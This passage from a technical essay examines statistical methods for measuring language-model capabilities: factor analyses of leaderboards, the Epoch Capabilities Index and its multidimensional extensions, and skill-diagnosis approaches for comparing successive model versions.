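| MMLU | Reasoning (0.64), comprehension (0.45) | Entailment and bias (0.64), social and ethical judgement (0.33) |

(A loading can slightly exceed 1 when the factors are correlated.) The reading tasks have roughly the same interpretation in both studies. But an analyst interpreting a higher MMLU score would conclude from the first study that reasoning had probably improved, and from the second that the model had become better at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

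### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. A distinct factor can emerge only if several tests share it. Burnell and colleagues included four language-modelling tests and found a language-modelling factor, while Ilić and Gignac included none, so they could not have found one. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from sections of MMLU, and they acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the general factor. Results can also differ between versions of the same leaderboard. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that attempts to improve a factor model of the Open LLM Leaderboard's first version often failed to converge, while the second version, which uses other benchmarks, had an interpretable structure. Overall, the leaderboard seemed to rank models on a single characteristic.

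The range of model sizes in a sample also affects how strong the general factor appears. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of an effect of its size, which is the same for both tests, and an independent part with a variance of 1. If the models differ greatly in size, the size effect might have a variance of 3, and the tests would correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the models are similar in size, the variance might be 0.25 and the correlation 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The general factor would be strong in the first sample and weak in the second, even though size affects scores in the same way in both. Burnell and colleagues' models ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The open models in Maimon and colleagues' sample ranged only from 2 billion to 27 billion.

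The researchers also chose different axes, as the rotation problem allows. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate, Maimon and colleagues kept theirs uncorrelated, and Ilić and Gignac put what all the tests had in common into a separate general factor. Such choices can make similar data seem to support opposite conclusions. Burnell and colleagues concluded that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic", but their results are also compatible with a single general ability that is almost identical to comprehension. Their comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, and language modelling correlated at 0.22 with reasoning. A general factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.43 on language modelling and 0.51 on reasoning would reproduce all three correlations, because 0.43 × 0.51 = 0.22. The correlations are also imprecise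 because the study covered only 29 models, and the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing the number of factors. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data, and it suggested a single factor for Ilić and Gignac's tests. Maimon and colleagues looked for factors that each explained more variance than an average test contributes and that together explained 85% of the variance, which gave them eight. When they extracted six or seven, some skills merged or disappeared. Extracting nine or ten added redundant factors but left the original eight largely intact. The eight also stayed largely intact when 30% of the models were removed at random. They present eight as a workable compromise.

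The stability depends on the method. Maimon and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises all the variation in scores, including variation specific to one test. The resulting model rankings on corresponding dimensions correlated with the original rankings at only 0.49 to 0.73. In favour of their own method, they note that the average of its eight skill scores correlated at 0.73 with human preferences among 13 models, compared with 0.28 for PCA. But a plain average of the task scores correlated at about 0.86, so this comparison is no reason to prefer the eight skills to a simple aggregate score.

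### Model size as a common cause

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so two tests can correlate even if they have no ability in common. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the parameter count correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.49 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. Removing the part of each factor that size predicts would reduce the three correlations between the factors from 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22 to about 0.14, 0.25 and −0.04. Much of the apparent general ability in that sample could be an effect of size. The link was weaker in Ilić and Gignac's sample, where parameter count explained about 25% of the variation in the general factor, with the largest gains below 10 billion parameters.

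Researchers who forecast AI performance treat size more directly. Scaling laws predict performance from a model's size or from the amount of computation used to train it. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) inserted a small set of abilities between computation and scores:

s = t log c + v,

score ≈ σ(βs + α).

Here c is the training computation and s is the list of a model's abilities. All models in a family, such as the different sizes of Llama 3.1, share the values t and v, which describe how efficiently that family turns computation into ability. Each benchmark has its own β and α, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory.

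As Kearns recounts, Ruan and colleagues estimated the abilities s by applying PCA to seven benchmark scores for 77 models. The first three components explained 96.7% of the variance, and the first alone explained about 80%. Using these components and the results of weaker models, they predicted stronger models' performance on complex tasks more accurately than with size or computation alone. But the components can predict well without correctly describing the abilities. The first component may largely reflect model size, and because PCA has no error term, the quirks of each benchmark's format end up in the ability estimates. Cai and colleagues criticise one earlier model of this type for giving every pair of model family and benchmark its own coefficient, which made it hard to interpret and poor at prediction.

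### Putting size before ability

Kearns tried to combine the two approaches, using 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The benchmark's designers chose tasks on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. In an ordinary five-factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all five. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in this factor, although size was not an input to the analysis.

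Increasing model size raises nearly all scores together, so the simplest way to reproduce the correlations between tests is a single factor with high loadings on every test. That factor tends to rank models by size.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size explicit. In the notation of the earlier factor model, it amounts to

f = w log n + u,

x′ = Lf + e.

In the first equation, a model's abilities, f, depend on its parameter count, n, with a separate weight in w for each ability. The term u allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. The second equation is the ordinary factor model, in which measurement error affects the observed scores but not the abilities themselves.

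The prime in x′ marks a change of scale. If x is the share of correct answers and r is the share expected from guessing, then, apart from constants for each subtask,

x′ = log((x − r) / (1 − x)).

A gain near the top of the percentage scale then counts for more than the same gain in the middle, as in item response theory.

The results support the model less clearly than Kearns concludes. Adding size improved both criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters. But the version with the new scale but without size had the best absolute fit. Its root-mean-square error of approximation, a standard measure of misfit, was 0.062, compared with 0.068 after adding size and 0.088 for the ordinary analysis. In the structured model, size affects a subtask only through the five abilities. The worse fit after adding size suggests that size also affects some subtasks in other ways.

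The new scale was enough to break up the dominant factor, although Kearns also says that including size exposes that factor as illusory. Including size barely changed how much of the shared variance the three largest factors explained, which was 41%, 37% and 14% without size and 41%, 36% and 14% with it. In the version with size, the first factor covers counting and simple parsing, the second covers logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third, present mostly in the largest models, covers keeping track of changes over several steps.

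Kearns compared predictions by leaving out one subtask at a time and estimating abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and the missing subtask on the lowest 80% of its scores, and used it to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the PCA method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for model size alone. The structured model beat PCA on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and one subtask, Temporal sequences, accounted for 70% of the gap in average error. Ability estimates clearly predicted scores better than size alone here, but the data do not show which method of estimating them is better.

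An error term also can't remove measurement errors that several tests share, because it absorbs only what is peculiar to one test. All 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on the leaderboard are multiple-choice, so a model that handles this format unusually well scores higher on all of them, and factor analysis counts the gain as ability. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites one study in which meaning-preserving changes to the input explained nearly half of the variance in performance, and another in which small reorderings of the answer choices moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking. Longer tests do not solve this problem, because every question uses the same prompt. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had a median reliability of 0.97, but that figure measures agreement between questions asked in one format.

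### Models with a common ancestor

Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are not independent, because their makers started from the same base models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models, and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller set of data). A thousand models fine-tuned from ten base models provide much less information about how abilities vary than a thousand models trained separately.

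Ancestry can also reverse the apparent relationship between two abilities. Suppose two models are fine-tuned from a weak base. One scores 45 on instruction following and 35 on mathematics, and the other scores 35 and 45. Two models fine-tuned from a strong base score 65 and 55, and 55 and 65, on the same tests. Within each family, a gain on one test goes with an equal loss on the other. But across all four models the tests correlate at +0.6, because the strong base raises both scores. A factor analysis of the pooled scores would find a general ability, even though fine-tuning involved a trade-off between the two abilities.

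Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, and found much the same results in samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models. This somewhat eases the concern about duplicates, but the filter could miss models derived from the same base model, because their names can be quite different. Kearns removed only models with incomplete results.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data on more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, controlling for the base model. It finds three abilities in a causal chain: general problem-solving influences instruction following, which influences mathematical reasoning. If the chain is right, training that improves instruction following should also improve mathematics, but training in mathematics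 need not improve instruction following.

The main analysis used models descended from four base models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. According to the study's project page, the method assumes that, among the descendants of one base, the abilities influence one another linearly and each also has an independent source of variation. The strength of these influences may differ between bases. The method also assumes that benchmark scores are linear mixtures of the abilities, with the same mixture for every base. If these assumptions hold, differences between the bases reveal the order in which the abilities influence one another.

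Even then, the abilities are only partly determined. An analyst can add any amount of an earlier ability to a later one, and adjust the causal links to match, without changing the predicted scores. For any single base, these amounts can be chosen to remove all the links, so the strength of a link within one base depends on how the analyst defines the abilities.

The assumptions may not hold. One is that the same mixture applies to every base model, which is a form of measurement invariance, but Jin and colleagues note that small Qwen and Llama models behave very differently on mathematics problems. Another is that ability and score have a linear relationship. Kearns's results favour a curved one, although it may be nearly linear among models of similar size. The sources of variation may also not be independent, since a developer who fine-tunes on instructions and mathematics together can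 raise both abilities without either causing the other.

When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models with fewer descendants, the second and third abilities stayed the same, but the first became a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following. They consider the link from general problem-solving to instruction following the more fragile of the two links.

They tested the other link by fine-tuning three of the bases on roughly 500 instruction-following examples, which also raised scores on the hardest mathematics problems. This is stronger evidence than any correlation on the leaderboard, because the researchers changed the training themselves. It also makes the third ability harder to name because, as they point out, some of the gains in mathematics scores may come from following instructions better, without any improvement in mathematical reasoning.

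### Applying the factors to one model

Factor models can also describe AI models outside the original sample. Maimon and colleagues left out 20 AI models one at a time, estimated each one's eight skills from its scores on 12 tasks, and used those estimates to reconstruct its scores on all 44 tasks. The mean squared error was 0.095, compared with a variance of about 1 for each task. A developer could apply the same method to two versions of a model and report how much each skill changed.

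A change in a model's estimated skills is only a weighted sum of changes in its test scores. If leaked answers raised its GSM8K score, its estimated skills would change even if its abilities had not. The weights also come from differences between models, and changes over time need not follow the same pattern, as is true of IQ. Gaps between actual and predicted scores can be more informative. If a new version gains far more on one benchmark than its estimated skills predict, something specific to that benchmark has probably changed, such as a narrow ability, training on similar questions or contamination.

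A factor model cannot detect a change in an ability that none of its tests measure. Kearns notes that BIG-Bench Hard does not assess safety. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025 because, according to its creators, its six benchmarks did not assess models' improving ability to reason and act as agents.

In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). The models came from different companies and years, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of the training. However, the sample included GPT-3 and its instruction-trained successor, InstructGPT, in the same four sizes. Comparing the two models at each size would have provided more direct evidence, because it would have held size constant and largely removed differences in ancestry.

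## The Epoch Capabilities Index with one, two and four dimensions

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every test. The most advanced models rarely do, because developers and outside testers each run the tests they prefer, and tests that separated the models of 2023 are often too easy for those of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is built for incomplete data and gives each model one number. Anthropic used its own version of the index when assessing Claude Mythos Preview.

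### How the index handles missing scores

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used the two-parameter formula from item response theory, but with a whole benchmark in place of a single question:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model should score 50%), and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

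Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores that exist, without filling in missing ones. Models that have taken several tests link those tests. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. That model's capability is 10 points above the first test's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the tests are 20 points apart in difficulty. A newer model that has taken only the harder test and scores 50% is therefore 10 points above the older model, and its expected score on the easier test is 88%.

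The 88% depends on the assumption that one ability determines the scores on both tests. If the newer model's developer had trained it only in the skills the harder test requires, the prediction could be far too high, and nobody could detect the error from the scores in the data.

The formula leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C for Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C for GPT-5 − C for Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

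In the original units of Ho and colleagues, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81, OpenAI's o3 had 2.51 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On the new scale, o3 would score about 147. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch fixes the two anchor models at 130 and 150 in every plausible solution, so they have no uncertainty, and the interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

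The choice of data also affects the index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. For each benchmark, Epoch takes a model's best score across settings such as thinking effort, so a model can rise in the index because someone ran it at a higher setting. Ho and colleagues also point out a weakness in using whole benchmarks instead of individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the models' answers would be the same.

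### The evidence for a single dimension

One number can summarise many tests only if the tests rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two tests produce identical rankings. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of tests, 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Rankings on a mathematics test therefore predict rankings on a coding test almost as well as they predict rankings on another mathematics test.

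Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, few enough that two unrelated tests would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. A single pair can therefore be misleading, but chance is very unlikely to produce a median of 0.73 over a hundred or more pairs. The spread of release dates is a bigger concern. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so disagreements between tests are easier to see. A wide range of model sizes similarly strengthens the general factor in leaderboard studies.

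Ho and colleagues also checked how well the single number predicted the benchmark scores it was calculated from. The average R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. The errors were partly systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can recognise places in images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different abilities.

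### The "Claudiness" component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for a pattern in the score differences that the general dimension doesn't explain. Burnham used principal component analysis, which requires a complete table, so the analysis included only models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar cases.

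The first component accounted for about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest dozen ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so it resembles an average of all the benchmarks. The second was borderline when compared with components from random data, and the remaining components were consistent with noise. These were the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
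|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

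Burnham interpreted the component as skill at agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, combined with weakness in vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague saw the same list and said "it's Claude". The five highest values all belonged to Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest all belonged to OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

A model's value on this component can rise without any gain in agentic skill, because a lower VideoMME score would raise it too. The method for filling in missing scores may also have affected the result. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours were other Claude models, the method would have filled its gaps using their scores, making the group look more uniform than it was.

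Epoch AI has since compared developers more directly. Its *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from mathematics or software tests alone. Epoch built a cybersecurity version separately because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with 160 overall, but worse on other tests. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude had a higher index for software than overall and a lower one for mathematics, though the mathematics index for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was less than one point lower.

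These gaps show a model's relative strengths at one time, but not whether models as a whole are improving faster at mathematics than at software. Epoch rescales each version of the index to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Even if GPT-5's lead were twice as large in mathematics as in software, each version would show a lead of 20 points.

### One deep ability or many trained together

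Burnham describes two worlds that could produce the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all of them.

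A factor model with two tests shows why scores alone barely distinguish the two worlds:

mathematics score = λ₁f + e₁,

coding score = λ₂f + e₂.

In the deep world, f is an ability, while in the contingent world it could be the developer's total effort, which goes into both mathematics and coding training. If the errors are unrelated, the covariance between the tests is λ₁λ₂Var(f) in both cases. A larger sample of models would give a more precise estimate of this covariance but would not show whether f is an ability or the developer's effort.

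There are past examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks. Burnham considers the Claude component a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence for it, but is not decisive, because training on one industry's tasks might also improve performance on others.

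Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias any collection of such tests. A more direct approach is to change a model's training and test it again, as Jin and colleagues did.

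In the deep world, a ten-point rise in the index would give an evaluator reason to expect that a particular dangerous ability had risen too, even if nobody had tested it. In the contingent world, the evaluator could infer little about that ability from the same rise unless the developer had trained that ability or a closely related one.

### What a point of the index means

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the size of an interval comes from the assumed S-shaped curve and that other curves fit the data about as well. In one comparison it cites, the S-shaped curve had an R² of 0.864, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% had an R² of 0.868.

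The choice matters when comparing the sizes of two gains. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark goes from 50% to 73% with one update and from 73% to 88% with the next. The two gains in capability are equal under the S-shaped curve, but under the straight line the first is about one and a half times as large as the second. The order of the three versions is the same either way, so the objection matters little if the index is used only to rank models. It is more serious for claims that progress has sped up or that one release was a bigger advance than another.

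The essay's other objection is that the general dimension depends on the mix of tests. If new, difficult benchmarks mostly test coding, that dimension tilts towards coding, and a model that is especially good at coding will rise in the index partly for that reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came out in the same period. The essay calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which is what a tilt would produce. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose content did not shift in this way, showed no acceleration.

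The essay concedes that this evidence is far from conclusive, because newer benchmarks might separate models better, in which case the index would be correct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Precision also falls as models approach the top of a test. Near a score of p, a small error in the score becomes an error in capability of about

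error in score / (αp(1 − p)).

With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, an error of 2 percentage points corresponds to 0.4 index points at a score of 50%, 2 points at 95% and almost 10 points at 99%. If scores vary less near the extremes, as Epoch's statistical model assumes, the uncertainty at 95% is 2.3 times as large as at 50%, instead of 5.3 times.

Saturation makes estimates least certain for the leading models, which score near the maximum on the most tests. Under the older method, Epoch AI put o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. It put Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Wide intervals can have other causes, as the much weaker o1-mini had one of about 5 points. A difference of two or three points between new models may be too small to show that anything improved. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores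 fall between 10% and 90%.

### Four axes in place of one

The case for a single dimension is much weaker when the data includes people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human results, treating each group of people as another model. On the full set of benchmarks, average humans ranked above experts. Most of the average humans' scores came from common-sense tests that people find easy and AI models had done badly on, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. The researchers got a sensible order only after removing eight of the 38 benchmarks.

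In August 2026 the lab's researchers replaced the single axis with four. They used the multidimensional form of item response theory, which adds abilities together, and required every loading to be positive. They treated each thinking-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker and added nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. Only 6% of the cells in the resulting table had scores, or about six per test-taker.

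That was too little to determine the axes. The researchers fitted the model many times from different starting points, and the runs settled on two different sets of axes. They then added two assumptions. One was a strict ordering of the human groups, under which, for example, experts are at least as good as educated non-specialists on every axis. The other was a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last, and improves more if more time has passed. These were the results:

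| Version | Sets of axes found | Predictive score relative to the final version |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | 1 | −1,000 |
| Four axes, no ordering assumptions | 2 | −107 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 2 | −109 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 2 | −191 |
| Four axes, both assumptions (final) | 1 | 0 |

The predictive score is the sum of the log probability densities that a version gives to scores left out of the fit. The 1,000-point improvement over one axis has a standard error of 33, so it is not due to chance. The four-axis version without ordering assumptions achieved roughly nine-tenths of this improvement, even though its runs disagreed about what the axes were. The data therefore give strong evidence that one dimension is too few, but much weaker evidence about which four to use. Part of the improvement probably comes from including people and the tests on which they beat AI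 models, so it overstates how much four axes would help in comparing AI models with one another.

The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on each one and on little else:

| Axis | Defining benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | WMDP Biology and Chemistry, GPQA science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic Capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
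| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

Even the final version had two solutions that fitted the scores equally well. Its ten runs agreed on the axes, but six placed the human groups differently from the other four. The solutions differed most on Agentic Capabilities, where the four runs placed the human groups 2.71 units lower on average. Leading models in August 2026 were just reaching the level of educated non-specialists on that axis in the six runs, but were about to pass every human group in the other four. The solutions also differed on whether leading models had passed average people on Fluid Intelligence. They differed by only 0.04 units on the science axis.

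The assumption about model families creates a problem when comparing two versions of a model. If the new version has no scores on the tests that define an axis, its estimated gain there comes largely from the expectation that new releases improve. This is clearest for Legacy QA. Nobody had run its eight purest benchmarks on a model released after mid-2024, so recent models' positions on that axis are mostly assumed. The researchers therefore left Legacy QA out of their forecasts.

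The researchers also tried a version in which tasks need several abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. There were too few scores for that failure to be evidence that abilities substitute for each other.

### Hazardous knowledge on the science axis

WMDP Biology and WMDP Chemistry are multiple-choice tests of knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They help define the same science axis as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a gain on the science axis could come from hazardous knowledge, ordinary science or mathematics.

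Suppose that FrontierMath and a WMDP test depend equally on the science axis and on nothing else, and that no model gets answers right by guessing. A new model scores 73% on FrontierMath, where its predecessor scored 27%, so its estimated ability rises by two units. Nobody has given it the WMDP test, but if its predecessor had scored 50% there, the new model's expected score would be 88%, even if its developer had trained it only in mathematics. The science axis would still rise even if a developer removed hazardous biology from the training data while improving everything else.

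The level of the axis is no better than its movement for judging whether a model has become dangerous. The lab's researchers estimate an 85% to 95% probability that leading models have passed each human group on it, and every model since 2023 was above the human baselines. The best model scored 87.5% on WMDP Biology and 80.9% on WMDP Chemistry, while specialists with doctorates scored 60.5% and 43.3%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the tests, which reward broad recall of a field more than the ability to do research. A specialist who scores 43% on questions from all of chemistry may know far more than the model about the one procedure that matters.

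The general index provides even less evidence on this point because Epoch AI's list of its benchmarks includes neither WMDP test. To find out whether hazardous knowledge had risen, an evaluator would need to give both versions of the model the WMDP tests under the same conditions and compare the gain with the one predicted from their other science scores.

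## Skill profiles of successive model versions

Factor analysts estimate axes from scores and name them afterwards, whereas test designers in education often name the skills first. They list the skills each question requires in a skill map (also called a Q-matrix), then use statistical models called cognitive diagnosis models to estimate from the answers which skills each pupil has.

In the simplest of these models, a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it, and needs every skill a question requires to answer it correctly. Suppose two versions of an AI model take a test with this map:

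| Question | Reading a table | Calculating a percentage | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Required | Not required | Right | Right |
| 2 | Not required | Required | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | Required | Required | Wrong | Right |

The total rises from one to three. According to the map, the old version could read tables but not calculate percentages, and the new version can do both, so the whole gain comes from percentages. But if the person who wrote the map had swapped the two column headings, the same answers would have fitted just as well, and we would have concluded that the model had learned to read tables. A map settles the rotation problem by assuming which column represents which skill, so its conclusions are only as reliable as its labels.

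### One hundred skills

*SkillEval*, released in October 2026, applies this approach to 3,811 language models and 9,523 items from five benchmarks. Labelling so many items by hand would be slow and expensive, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, list two to four skills needed to solve each item, in phrases such as "factoring higher degree polynomials over integers". The instructions banned general labels such as "logical reasoning".

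This produced 13,276 different phrases, many of them near-duplicates. The researchers converted each phrase into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar phrases into 100 clusters, which became the skills. In the map, an item requires a skill if at least one of its phrases belongs to that skill's cluster. The average skill has about 139 items, but 36% of the skills have fewer than ten.

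Some clusters are less coherent than their names suggest. One of the 451 items in the "Quadratic Formula" cluster asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a when a is between −6 and −2 and b is between 3 and 5. Solving it does not require the quadratic formula.

The diagnosis model gives each language model a mastery value, θₖ, between 0 and 1 for each skill k. Each item has a difficulty, dₖ, for each skill and a single discrimination, a:

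zₖ = a qₖ (θₖ − dₖ),

P(correct) = σ(h(z₁, ..., z₁₀₀)).

The skill map entry qₖ is 1 if the item requires skill k and 0 otherwise, so only the required skills affect the result. The function h is a small neural network, constrained so that greater mastery never lowers the chance of success.

The network learns from the data how skills combine, so either of two skills may be enough on one item, while another item requires both. A puzzle about trading books required keeping track of both events and objects. Models that had mastered both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 33% and 22% for models that had mastered only one or the other. On an instruction-following item, by contrast, models that had mastered only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time.

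To profile a new model, the researchers keep the items' parameters and the network fixed and estimate only the model's 100 mastery values. This requires many answers from the model. Even with 500 answers to items chosen to be informative, the estimates correlated at only 0.66 with those based on all 7,618 available answers.

The estimates also start from the pattern found in 3,048 earlier models, so an answer to a question testing one skill shifts the estimates for related skills. If earlier models that were good at algebra were usually good at geometry too, a new version that improved only at algebra will initially have its geometry estimate rise somewhat as well. Only enough answers to geometry questions can correct this error.

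### Before and after instruction tuning

*SkillEval* also compares 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow users' requests. Because both models in each pair come from the same base model, the comparison avoids the differences in origin that complicate leaderboard studies. On average, estimated mastery rose by more than 0.01 on 38 skills and fell by more than 0.01 on 36. A single average over all skills would have hidden most of these changes.

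However, 0.01 is a tiny change on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of these differences are probably due to chance. At the usual 5% significance level, tests on 100 skills would produce about five false positives if tuning had changed nothing. The researchers therefore divided the significance level by 100, a method called the Bonferroni correction, and 14 differences remained significant. Eleven were gains, mostly in following instructions, and three were losses of at most 0.06.

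The gain in instruction following is well supported. Skills tested mainly by IFEval, a benchmark that checks requirements such as word limits, rose by an average of 0.126 and rose in every model family. The evidence that tuning harmed a third of all skills is much weaker. Some losses may still be real, since skills tested mainly by MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories, fell on average in every family.

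These averages may not describe any particular pair. A skill that improved in half the pairs and declined by the same amount in the other half would show no average change. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of learning to follow instructions, because a developer may have added mathematics or programming data during the same training.

### A tree built from scores

A fixed list of skills can miss the distinction that matters between two versions. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the models' scores to help choose the categories. The method divides a benchmark into a tree of smaller and smaller groups. At each step, a language model reads the questions and reference answers and proposes ten ways to divide them, for example by topic or by type of reasoning. It is given no information about how the tested models answered.

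The method then uses the scores to choose among the proposals. It favours divisions that make each model's results more uniform within groups and increase the differences between models. Suppose two models each answer half of 200 questions correctly. One gets every question about numbers right and every question about names wrong, and the other does the opposite. Separating numbers from names reduces the variance of each model's results within a group from 0.25 to 0 and raises the variance between the two models' averages from 0 to 0.25. Separating long questions from short ones would do neither if length were unrelated to success.

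Chen and colleagues used such a tree to compare GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4 on DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic. Their overall scores differed by only 0.7 points, but GPT-5.4 was better at extracting the names of people and places (by 12.5 points for places). It was worse at counting touchdowns, basic arithmetic, adding up one sports team's results (by 11.8 points) and calculations with large numbers (by 41.2 points).

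Luck could explain some of these gaps. By default, the method requires at least 100 questions in each group when it builds a tree. Suppose two equally good models each answer 78% of questions correctly, their errors are unrelated, and an analyst compares them on ten groups of 100 questions. The largest gap would typically be about 11 points. The changes of 11.8 and 12.5 points are therefore close to what luck alone would produce, but a drop of 41.2 points in a group of that size would be far too large to be luck.

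The groups of questions used for comparison may be small. On MMLU-Pro, Chen and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.0% on anatomical reasoning and GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%. These scores match 17 and 13 correct answers out of 21. With ten groups of 21 questions each, the largest gap between models this accurate would typically be about 20 points by luck alone.

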